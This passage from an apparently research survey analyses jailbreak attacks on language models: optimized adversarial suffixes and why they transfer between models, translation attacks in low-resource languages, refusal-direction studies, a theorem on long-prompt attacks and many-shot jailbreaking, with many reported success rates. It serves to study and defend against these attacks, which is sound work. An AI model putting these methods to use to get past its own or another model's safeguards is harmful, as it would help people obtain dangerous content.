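In the last column, each request gets four attempts, one with each suffix, and for PaLM 2 the researchers also checked eight replies to each prompt. Estimates of the attack's strength on open models also vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates for this method on Llama 2-7B from 23.7% to 88%.

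### What the forecast rested on

The conjecture comes close to predicting a new family of attacks. It was that optimized text could break safety-trained models that read only text, and it came before anyone had shown a strong attack of this kind. It also went against the most direct evidence, since the best search available had just failed on Vicuna more than 90% of the time.

But the forecast was vague. Carlini and colleagues wrote that an improved attack "may be able to" work and gave no success rate, so it's hard to say what result would have proved them wrong. They also didn't forecast the more surprising result, that a suffix made on small open models would work on new requests to closed ones. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both papers, so work on the suffixes may already have been under way when the conjecture appeared.

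Transfer had some precedent. Zou and colleagues cite two earlier results, neither of which involved getting past a refusal. In 2019, strings optimized on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. In 2023, about half of a set of short prompts made to draw toxic text from GPT-2 also drew it from a later OpenAI model.

Carlini and colleagues reasoned that people can nearly always find inputs that make a trained network misbehave, and that chat models are trained networks. Their forecast did not depend on any account of how models refuse, and the same argument would apply to a model trained to do something else. Because the argument was so general, they could use it to predict an attack that nobody had made to work, but not to predict which strings would succeed or which models would resist them.

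Wei and colleagues published their account of two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, in the same month as the suffixes. The idea of competing objectives helped with the attack, because prefix injection, which asks the model to open by agreeing, suggested what the search should aim for. But prefix injection relies on an instruction that the model understands and follows, and nothing in the account implies that a meaningless string could have the same effect. In the table above, asking Claude 1 for an agreeing opening never worked, while one suffix worked on more than a third of requests. The two attacks are partly linked, because Zou and colleagues noticed that some suffixes, though not others, contained readable fragments that roughly asked for the desired opening.

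Gibberish is also a poor fit for mismatched generalization, since it is not a language that the model learned in pretraining. The account could still apply if the suffix makes the whole prompt unfamiliar while leaving the request readable. But then random gibberish should work as well, and in Arditi and colleagues' test it left the refusal direction nearly intact. Both failure modes can accommodate suffixes after the fact, but neither predicted them or gives a reason to expect that a string found on Vicuna will work on GPT-3.5.

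Zou and colleagues wondered why nobody had built the attack earlier, since it made only small changes to existing methods. They suspected that researchers had been concentrating on text classifiers, and fooling a classifier with a string of junk shows very little. Language models had only recently become capable enough for anyone to want to extract harmful answers from them. If they are right, the attack required a reason to try and a somewhat better search method, but not a theory of refusal.

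### How a suffix takes over the end of the prompt

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used the same search method to make about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2-2B. They optimized each suffix for a single request and then tried it on 741 requests. They define a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it works. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

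A suffix can affect later tokens only through attention, so the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the suffix's attention routes one at a time. When they stopped the template tokens just before the reply from attending to the suffix, nearly every jailbreak failed. Blocking the other routes only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

They then wrote an agreeing opening into the reply and repeated the test. For most suffixes, blocking the route to the template tokens still undid more than 60% of the jailbreaks. So the suffixes do more than produce an agreeing opening, even though the search selected them only for that.

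Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They paired 300 failed prompts with successful ones that contained the same request, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one. Most of the failed jailbreaks then succeeded. Arditi and colleagues had seen attention shift towards a single suffix but had not tested whether the shift helped the jailbreak succeed. Ben-Tov and colleagues' two experiments are good causal evidence that it does, at least in Gemma 2-2B.

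To measure how far a suffix takes over, let y be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and let yₛ be the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

(yₛ·y) / (y·y).

The dominance scores of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1. If y is (4, 0) and yₛ is (3, 1), the suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the optimized suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other endings the researchers tried, and the harmful request contributed correspondingly little. The other endings included ordinary sentences, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak.

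Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance in layer 20 and universality was 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.62. The researchers chose the layer using ten requests and got similar values on 20 others. The relationship also held when they measured dominance only in prompts that the model refused, so dominance isn't just a side effect of a successful jailbreak.

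This is prediction within a family of attacks. Someone with a new suffix and the model's weights can estimate how widely the suffix will work before the model generates any output. The estimate is rough, since a correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in ranks.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested the explanation with two interventions. When they changed the search to favor dominance, average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% in Gemma 2-2B, from 2.1% to 9.5% in Llama 3.1-8B and from 35.1% to 38.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they weakened the strongest contributions to the template tokens, the success rate of existing suffixes fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, while scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points or less. The explanation predicts both results. However, both tests covered only suffixes from this kind of search, and the handwritten jailbreak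 had much lower dominance, so other families of jailbreaks may work differently.

### Why a suffix works on some requests and not others

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines whether the refusal direction can explain how widely a suffix transfers. Sarah Ball also led the study of jailbreak vectors, with a different group. For each of four open models, the researchers made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

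They took three measurements for each pair. Let r be the refusal direction, a the activation at the end of the plain request, and a′ the activation once the suffix is added.

- Refusal connectivity is r·a, the strength of the refusal signal before the attack.
- Suffix push is r·a − r·a′, the amount by which the suffix lowers that signal.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of a′ − a that lies at right angles to r.

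If r is (1, 0), a is (6, 2) and a′ is (1, 5), the refusal connectivity is 6, the push is 5 and the orthogonal shift is 3. The first two measurements follow from the idea that a suffix works by lowering the refusal signal. The third would detect effects that this idea doesn't cover.

The researchers fitted a regression that predicts success from these measurements and their products. It also allows for some requests being easier to jailbreak, and some suffixes being stronger, for reasons nobody measured. The table gives the marginal R², which is the share of variation that the measurements alone account for. The last column shows how much the odds of success rise when push increases by one standard deviation and the other measurements are average.

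| Suffixes made on → tested on | Marginal R² | Effect of push on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B → same model | 0.69 | ×21 |
| Llama 2-7B → same model | 0.59 | ×37 |
| Vicuna 13B → same model | 0.50 | ×32 |
| Llama 3.2-1B → same model | 0.19 | ×3 |
| Llama 3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-3B | 0.35 | ×4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B → Llama 3.2-1B | 0.04 | not significant |

Push had the largest effect in three of the four single-model tests. The exception was Vicuna, where the strength of the original refusal signal mattered more. Orthogonal shift mattered less, and it was associated with more success in Qwen and Llama 3.2 but less in Vicuna and Llama 2. A separate analysis ruled out the simpler explanation that suffixes carry over to requests with similar meanings, because similarity of meaning accounted for less than 5% of the variation in every model.

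Within a single model, the refusal direction explains a good deal about which suffixes work. But a high R² on the pairs used to fit the regressions doesn't establish that the same formula would predict the success of new suffixes. The explanation also does worst where an attacker would most want it to work. When suffixes were transferred from Qwen, which is easy to jailbreak, to the more resistant Llama 3.2, none of the three measurements had a significant effect. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successes, which gave the regression little data. That is reasonable, but the study still doesn't show why the rare successful transfers succeed.

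Two experiments tested the findings more directly. In the first, the researchers had Vicuna reword requests, expecting wordings with a weaker refusal signal to be easier to jailbreak. These were only slightly easier, with correlations of −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. In the second, they changed the search to reward push and tried six strengths of the reward on Llama 3.2. The best setting raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% of 40,000 pairs, while the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. In a smaller test, rewarding orthogonal shift raised the success rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at best. The researchers chose the best settings using these same results, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

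By the grades, the regressions are mostly fitted after the fact, while the two experiments test predictions within a family. The effects were in the predicted direction but small.

### Why attacks carry over between models

Zou and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that the suffixes transferred best to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna is partly a copy of it. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Earlier research on images had shown that attacks transfer well between a model and its distilled copy, a second model trained to imitate the first. Zou and colleagues proposed testing their explanation by distilling other models in the same way and seeing whether attacks on them became more successful.

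Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a version of this test on open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They first surveyed 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak, most of them unrelated to suffix search, to 313 harmful requests and scored ten replies to each prompt with the StrongREJECT judge. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as its average score.

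To compare two models, they ran both on 10,000 prompts, all harmless so that the measure wouldn't depend on how the models refuse. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. If the lists share 60 prompts, together they contain 140 different prompts, and the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43.

They then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. Their measure is the probability that a prompt that jailbreaks the second model was stronger on the first model than a prompt that fails on the second model. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most similar pairs of models always scored well. Scores for less similar pairs varied, and some were also high. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

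This measure depends on how the prompts rank, not on how many succeed. If only ten prompts succeed on a well-protected model, and they are the ten strongest on another model, the score is perfect even though almost nothing transferred. The survey therefore helps predict which attacks will transfer, but not how many.

In the distillation test, Angell and colleagues used three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, they trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, mixing in the student's own refusals so that it stayed safe. Training Qwen2.5-14B on Gemma 2-27B's answers, for example, raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. Adversarial suffixes made on the distilled student also transferred better than those made on the original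 student.

Zou and colleagues' explanation implied this result, and they had described the test two years earlier. It is a successful prediction, within a family, of which models an attack will work on. It is less certain that similar representations are the reason, because distillation also changes how the student words its answers, and transfer did not rise in step with the measured similarity. The 2025 paper calls the effect of similarity causal, but the abstract in the 2026 conference proceedings, retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, says only that distillation "systematically increases transfer".

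Angell and colleagues think their results count against mismatched generalization. They believe jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. But the two ideas are compatible. If two models represent prompts alike and their developers used similar safety examples, their safety training would probably leave the same gaps.

The 2026 abstract adds that role-play jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers and attributes the difference to quirks of individual models. A simpler reason may be that many of the smaller open models can't read common ciphers at all.

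Other work suggests limits to this account. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that suffixes transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. Models whose safety training used preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons of better and worse responses, were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes developed directly against them. Models that had learned only from examples of good responses were much easier to jailbreak. Comparing models on harmless prompts could miss this difference.

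Fitting a suffix closely to the source model can also reduce transfer. Zou and colleagues noticed that transfer to closed models first rose and then fell as their search went on. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar effect between requests. Suffixes that the search had fitted poorly to their own request worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for well-fitted ones. "Strength on the source model" therefore predicts transfer only if it means getting harmful answers to a range of requests, rather than succeeding at the search's own objective.

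*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that transfer depends on attacking the input. In image classifiers, changes to the pixels carried over from one network to another, while changes made directly to internal activations hardly did. This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' result, because their measure compares which prompts each model places close together and ignores the numbers it uses to represent them. Two models could group prompts the same way but represent them with different numbers, so a change to the activations that works in one might not work in the other.

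It is easier to predict whether a jailbreak will carry over between models when they have a common origin. In *One Leak Away* (2025), researchers trained probes to predict which jailbreaks would carry over from Llama 2-7B's chat model to versions that others had trained further. The probes were right at least about 75% of the time on a version not used to train them. They also need the jailbreak prompt itself to make a prediction.

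### Suffixes on later models

Suffixes made on open models rarely work on the newer closed models that researchers have tested. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a single attempt with Zou and colleagues' method succeeded 97% of the time on Vicuna and 98% on GPT-3.5, but only 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. The nearly identical rates on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 again fit the idea that Vicuna is partly a copy of GPT-3.5.

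*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Strings optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Readable attacks that GPT-5 wrote against itself, and revised based on the replies, succeeded about 5% of the time.

Transfer can fail even within one model family. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a suffix made on Gemma 2-2B jailbroke that model on 10 of the 22 requests used to make it and 7 of 22 new ones. The suffix never worked on the larger Gemma 2-9B.

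Direct attacks have become harder too, at least with a modest search. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured success rates of 62.6% on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama model with one billion and 4.0% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They attribute the decline to size, but the three models also differ in how their developers trained them. Attacks on closed models may also fail because a company's filter catches the strange string before the model answers. Zou and colleagues suspected this of Claude's chat interface in 2023.

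None of these figures comes from the strongest models of late 2026. Low success rates may also reflect weak searches, as they did in June 2023. *Claudini* (2026) reports that improved searches that used the weights of a recent open safeguard model got up to 80% of harmful test requests past it, while existing methods got less than half past it.

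## Were attacks in low-resource languages foreseen, and why have they weakened?

Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalization in July 2023 and listed translation among the ways to disguise a request, but they did not measure how well it worked. Developers had reported that safety training carries over from one language to another, which gave some reason to doubt that translation would work. Three months later, two research groups showed that models refused far less reliably in some low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

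### The attacks of October 2023

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. They then sorted the replies by hand. These are the results for English and the four low-resource languages:

| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
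| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

At least one of the four low-resource languages worked on 79% of the requests. This figure allows four attempts at each request, and it would be 84% if success in each language were independent of the others. Four attempts succeeded on only 22% of requests in languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Thai and Hebrew, and 11% in high-resource languages, such as Italian and Chinese, so the number of attempts does not explain the difference between the groups.

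Many attempts failed because GPT-4 misunderstood the request. It sometimes translated the text into English instead of answering it, and it once thought a request for a computer script was about a play. In Hmong, 86% of the replies that were clear enough to classify were harmful, so the main obstacle to the attacks was the model's poor grasp of the language. Mismatched generalization would lead us to expect this.

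Deng, Zhang and colleagues published similar findings the same month in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages. The share of GPT-4's answers that were harmful was 1.0% in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages, 4.1% in medium-resource ones and 10.2% in low-resource ones. The corresponding figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 0.6%, 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9%.

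These rates are much lower than those for Zulu and Scots Gaelic, but they are for different low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Where the two studies overlap, their results are sometimes close. For example, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 12.7% of requests in Bengali in one study and 13.3% in the other. The amount of text available in a language is only a rough guide to how vulnerable a model is in that language. GPT-3.5 answered 18.1% of requests in Thai, a medium-resource language in this study, but 7.9% in both Swahili and Vietnamese, although the web has far more text in Vietnamese than in Swahili.

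### What kind of prediction this was

Yong and colleagues justified publishing the attack partly by arguing that others would find it anyway, because translation tools are easy to use and researchers already knew about mismatched generalization. They regarded their results as an example of this, but acknowledged that they had shown only how the attack gets past GPT-4's safeguards, not why, since OpenAI had not disclosed how the model learned these languages.

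They made their remark after finding the attack, so any credit for predicting it belongs to Wei and colleagues. By the grades set out earlier, Wei and colleagues made a prediction across families, because they developed their account from disguises such as Base64 and extended it to translation, which they had not tested. The prediction also risked being wrong, because the developers' reports suggested otherwise.

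Wei and colleagues' list falls short of predicting a new family of attacks, because earlier attacks had already mixed languages within a prompt or given the model the role of an unrestricted translator. They also named no language, model or success rate, so their list was consistent with both a weak result in French and a strong one in Zulu. Their account implies that the attack should work best in languages that are rare but not too rare, although nobody seems to have published that prediction before the results came out.

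### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

A model might answer a harmful request in Zulu because it fails to detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse. Researchers who have tested open models disagree about which explanation is right.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They computed a refusal direction from the English requests and removed it from the models' activations. The models then answered far more harmful requests in every language. Directions computed from the German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, with the models usually answering around 90% or more of the harmful requests. The models therefore seem to use much the same refusal mechanism in all these languages.

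If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain why it fails more often in some languages. Wang and colleagues proposed that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be the average distance between its activations and those of its own group, and b the average distance to the other group. The score is

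(b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

averaged over all requests. If a is 3 and b is 4, the score is 0.25. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. In the table, each cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, followed by the silhouette score.

| Language | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9%, 0.50 | 9.6%, 0.39 | 0.4%, 0.31 |
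| German | 3.5%, 0.22 | 13.5%, 0.24 | 1.4%, 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9%, 0.23 | 14.9%, 0.20 | 3.1%, 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0%, 0.24 | 21.0%, 0.21 | 4.5%, 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9%, 0.32 | 74.0%, 0.29 | 56.6%, 0.23 |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, as it should if the explanation is correct. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the fewest refusals. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba scores high because its harmful requests form a compact group, even though that group is poorly separated from the harmless requests. If that is right, the silhouette score can't be used to predict which languages a model will fail in.

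Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very few resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

When a model already answers 92% of requests, removing a refusal direction can't raise that much further. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining gap each direction closed,

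(rate after removal − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A value of 1 means removing the direction stopped every remaining refusal, 0 means removing it had no effect, and a negative value means refusals became more common. The table applies the formula to Ivanova's rates.

| Direction computed from | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
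| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction works in all four languages, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't work even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses do not reliably affect refusal in any language. The second conclusion is a little too strong, because the Tajik direction closed almost two thirds of the gap in Belarusian. The Bashkir and Tajik directions may be poor because the model rarely refuses in those two languages, which leaves little refusal activity to average. The layer also matters, since the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one at the layer Ivanova used but more similar several layers later.

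The silhouette scores fit the explanation better here than they did for Wang and colleagues. English scored 0.36, Belarusian scored 0.17, and Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir all scored below 0.09. But these results come from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked. The failure rates also count every reply that isn't a refusal, including confused ones. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of requests, but the attack success rate was only 16%. The failure rates could overstate attack success even more in Bashkir and Tajik, which the model probably understands less well.

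In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that models do represent the harm in these requests. They tested the same three models as Wang and colleagues in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They also refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. Qwen did especially badly in Amharic, refusing 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones.

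Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each request by how far its activations pointed along it. They then calculated the probability that a harmful request would score higher than a harmless one in the same language. This probability was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance (0.5) in all of them. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores overall. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5, and harmless requests score 0 to 2 in both English and Khmer. If harmful requests score 8 to 10 in English and 3 to 4 in Khmer, the model refuses them in English but not in Khmer, even though the score separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both languages.

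To test this, the researchers added the direction to Qwen's activations. Qwen then refused more harmful requests in low-resource languages, and refusals peaked at a larger added amount than in high-resource languages, as expected if the signal is present but too weak. They also built a method that classifies each request, then adds the direction if the request is classified as harmful and removes it if not. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 15 to 42 points in Qwen, from 60 to 80 in Gemma and from 27 to 42 in Llama. Without those examples, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse.

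These experiments are good evidence that models keep some usable safety signal in low-resource languages, but it is less clear that the signal represents harm. The researchers chose the layer where removing the direction most reduced refusals, much as Arditi and colleagues did for the refusal direction. They took the activations at the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal rather than harm. The direction may therefore represent a refusal that is too weak to take effect. Repeating the test with activations from the end of the request would help settle this.

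The failures that remained after the intervention also differed between models. In Gemma, 94% were requests that the classifier had wrongly labeled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly labeled harmful but that the model did not refuse even with the direction added. The term "action failures" therefore describes Qwen better than Gemma.

The two explanations may describe the same weakened signal. The silhouette score depends on distances in the whole activation space, while Aziz and colleagues looked only at the order of requests along one direction. If harmful requests move closer to harmless ones without changing places with them, separation falls but their order stays the same.

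### How well translation works now

Two studies from May 2026 suggest that plain translation no longer gets past most commercial models. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 harmful requests to seven models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, with rates of 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model's rate was still lowest in English.

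Marx and Dunaiski compare their Swahili results with the 83.5% rate that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in 2023, but that earlier test added a popular role-play prompt in English. For plain translation into Swahili, the 2023 rate was only 7.9%, so it could not have fallen much. The evidence for a decline is stronger in Zulu, where GPT-4 answered 53% of requests in 2023 and GPT-4o answered less than 10% in the newer study. However, the two studies used different requests, and Marx and Dunaiski kept only those that machine translation preserved especially well.

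Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, compared English and Korean on 14 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Korean is not a low-resource language, but GPT-3.5 had answered about 10% of harmful requests in it in 2023, compared with under 1% in English. Lee and colleagues reduced each harmful request to one or two plain sentences and measured how often the models complied. These are the changes when the same requests were in Korean:

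| Models | Change in compliance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Five closed models (average) | −4.5 |
| Five open models (average) | +6.0 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korean) | −15.0 |
| Kanana 2 (Korean) | −7.1 |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open (Korean) | close to 0 |

Translating attacks into Korean now makes them less successful on average against the closed models, but still makes them more successful against the open ones. This is partly because models are more cautious in Korean. They also refused harmless requests more often in Korean than in English, in some cases about twice as often.

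When the requests included jailbreak techniques such as role-play, however, translating them into Korean lowered a score for the harmfulness of the replies by about 10 points on average, and by 28 for Mistral Large 3, an open model. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 were exceptions. Lee and colleagues think this is partly because people had refined the prompts in English against American models, and translation spoiled wording that the attacks depended on. The results for plain requests support this explanation, since the open models complied with those more in Korean.

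Other studies suggest that jailbreak wording can work less well when translated. In 2023, Deng and colleagues combined translated requests with the English role-play prompt and got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 80.9% of the time. Translating the role-play prompt as well cut the rate to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. For *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and colleagues had people translate 363 English attacks into Mexican Spanish. The text versions succeeded less often in Spanish than in English on GPT-5 (10.5% compared with 17.7%) and Pixtral Large (33.3% compared with 55.4%), but slightly more often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Omni.

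The attack has weakened unevenly. The small open models that Aziz and colleagues tested, all from 2024, still failed to refuse more than half of harmful requests in low-resource languages. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Did any account predict the decline?

Nobody seems to have forecast that plain translation attacks would largely stop working on commercial models within three years. But mismatched generalization implies that the attacks should fail if safety training includes examples in the neglected languages.

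Deng and colleagues confirmed this in the paper that reported the attack. They trained GPT-3.5 further on 500 examples in ten languages, and 30% of the examples showed how to respond to a harmful request. Harmful answers to translated requests fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. In a smaller test, they varied the share of these safety examples. With none, 82% of replies were safe, compared with 93% when they made up 30% of the data and 98% when they made up all of it. But as the share rose, accuracy on two tests of general ability fell from 47% to 41% and then to 35%. The safety examples clearly made replies safer, but the researchers tested the same languages they had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether safety training in some languages would protect others.

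SeaLLM-v2, an open model built for Southeast Asian languages, offers a less controlled comparison. It gave harmful answers to 4.4% of requests in Thai, which its training had covered, compared with 18.1% for GPT-3.5. In Swahili, which its developers had not focused on, the rates were 30.5% for SeaLLM-v2 and 7.9% for GPT-3.5. Coverage in training seems to matter a great deal, but SeaLLM-v2 also had extra pretraining in the languages it handled well, so it may have refused more in those languages because it understood them better.

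Models' better understanding of low-resource languages could explain part of the decline. If a model uses one refusal mechanism for many languages, as Wang and colleagues found, then learning a language well might connect it to safety training that took place mostly in English. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, expected that each new ability tends to open a new way around refusals. If a model gets more pretraining in Zulu but no safety examples in it, its refusals in Zulu should become more reliable under the first view and less reliable under the second, at least until developers catch up.

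Developers may also have patched the attack directly, since Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about it before publishing. But a patch limited to the languages in their study would not explain the low rates in Afrikaans, Swahili and Xhosa, which they had not tested. Either the fix was broader or those languages were never as vulnerable as Zulu. Companies don't publish enough about their training data or filters to settle this.

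Translation quality is a less likely cause of the decline. Marx and Dunaiski call it the critical factor, based mainly on multi-turn conversations. When native speakers reworked the machine translations and carried on the conversations themselves, the success rate rose from 49.1% to 61.7% in Zulu and from 45.7% to 58.0% in Xhosa. But it also rose in English, which needed no translation, from 72.7% to 88.1%. Much of the improvement probably came from people adapting to the model's replies. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that machine translations worked slightly better than human ones, with average success rates of 11.2% and 10.2%. Poor translations can make an attack fail, but they could explain the decline only if they had become worse since 2023.

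## Can theorems and scaling laws predict attacks that use long prompts or many attempts?

Some attacks rely more on the number of examples or attempts than on disguising the request. An attacker can fill a long prompt with examples of a model misbehaving, or send thousands of variations of one request. Because these are easy to count, researchers have looked for mathematical rules that relate the count to the chance of success. One is a theorem published a year before the attack that most closely matches what it describes. The others are scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to measurements.

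### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (first version April 2023) that if safety training makes a behavior rare without removing it, then under certain conditions some prompts will still bring it out. Longer prompts can do so more reliably.

The proof treats the model as a mixture. Let P be the probability that the model gives to a text when it has no prompt. Then

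P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad one. The components could correspond to different sources of training text, some abusive and some polite. Any distribution can be split in two like this, so the formula alone assumes very little. The real assumptions concern the two components:

- P₋ must stay badly behaved after any prompt. If B scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), the average score under P₋ must never rise above some negative number γ.
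- The components must be distinguishable. Each new sentence drawn from P₋ must be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by an average log ratio of more than β, however long the text already is.

If both conditions hold, then for any small ε there is a prompt after which the model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than about

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

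sentences. It works through Bayes' rule. As the model reads the prompt, the odds of the bad component are multiplied by how much more probable that component makes the text.

In a hypothetical case, the harmful component starts with a weight of 0.001, and each example in the prompt is twice as likely under it as under the safe component. The odds of the harmful component start at 1 to 999, and ten examples multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises its weight to about 51%. The weight is about 3% after five examples and 97% after fifteen. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a length of about 15 examples.

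Safety training increases the required attack length only logarithmically. If it cut the starting weight another thousandfold, to one in a million, the attacker would need only ten more examples to reach 51%. Wolf and colleagues also considered a defense that generates n replies and shows only the best-behaved one. This adds (log n)/β to the length, so in the example, picking the best of 1,000 replies would also require about ten more examples. A protective system prompt helps more, because the attack has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the safe component, so the attacker has to outweigh those too.

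Most language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so developers can't easily avoid the theorem's conclusion by removing a behavior completely. The distinguishability assumption is easier to doubt, because the theorem treats the prompt and the reply as one stream of text, while a chat model learns that users and assistants write differently. If the safe component predicts that attackers will paste in harmful examples, those examples are no more likely under the harmful component and don't change the odds between the two.

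In a later version of the paper, Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B's chat model. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable, to stand in for P₋, and fed sentences from it to the original. The fitted curve implied that about three sentences would be enough to change the original's replies, which was close to the length at which they changed. This supports the mechanism, but the test covered personality and opinions rather than harmful requests.

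### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, April 2024) describes an attack that looks much like the one in the proof. The attacker writes a long imaginary dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, then adds the real request at the end. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, five example exchanges had no effect, but 256 worked consistently across several tasks.

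Two papers from 2023 had already described a version of the attack that used a handful of examples, under the names few-shot hacking and in-context attack. The long version became practical when context windows, the amount of text a model can read at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023.

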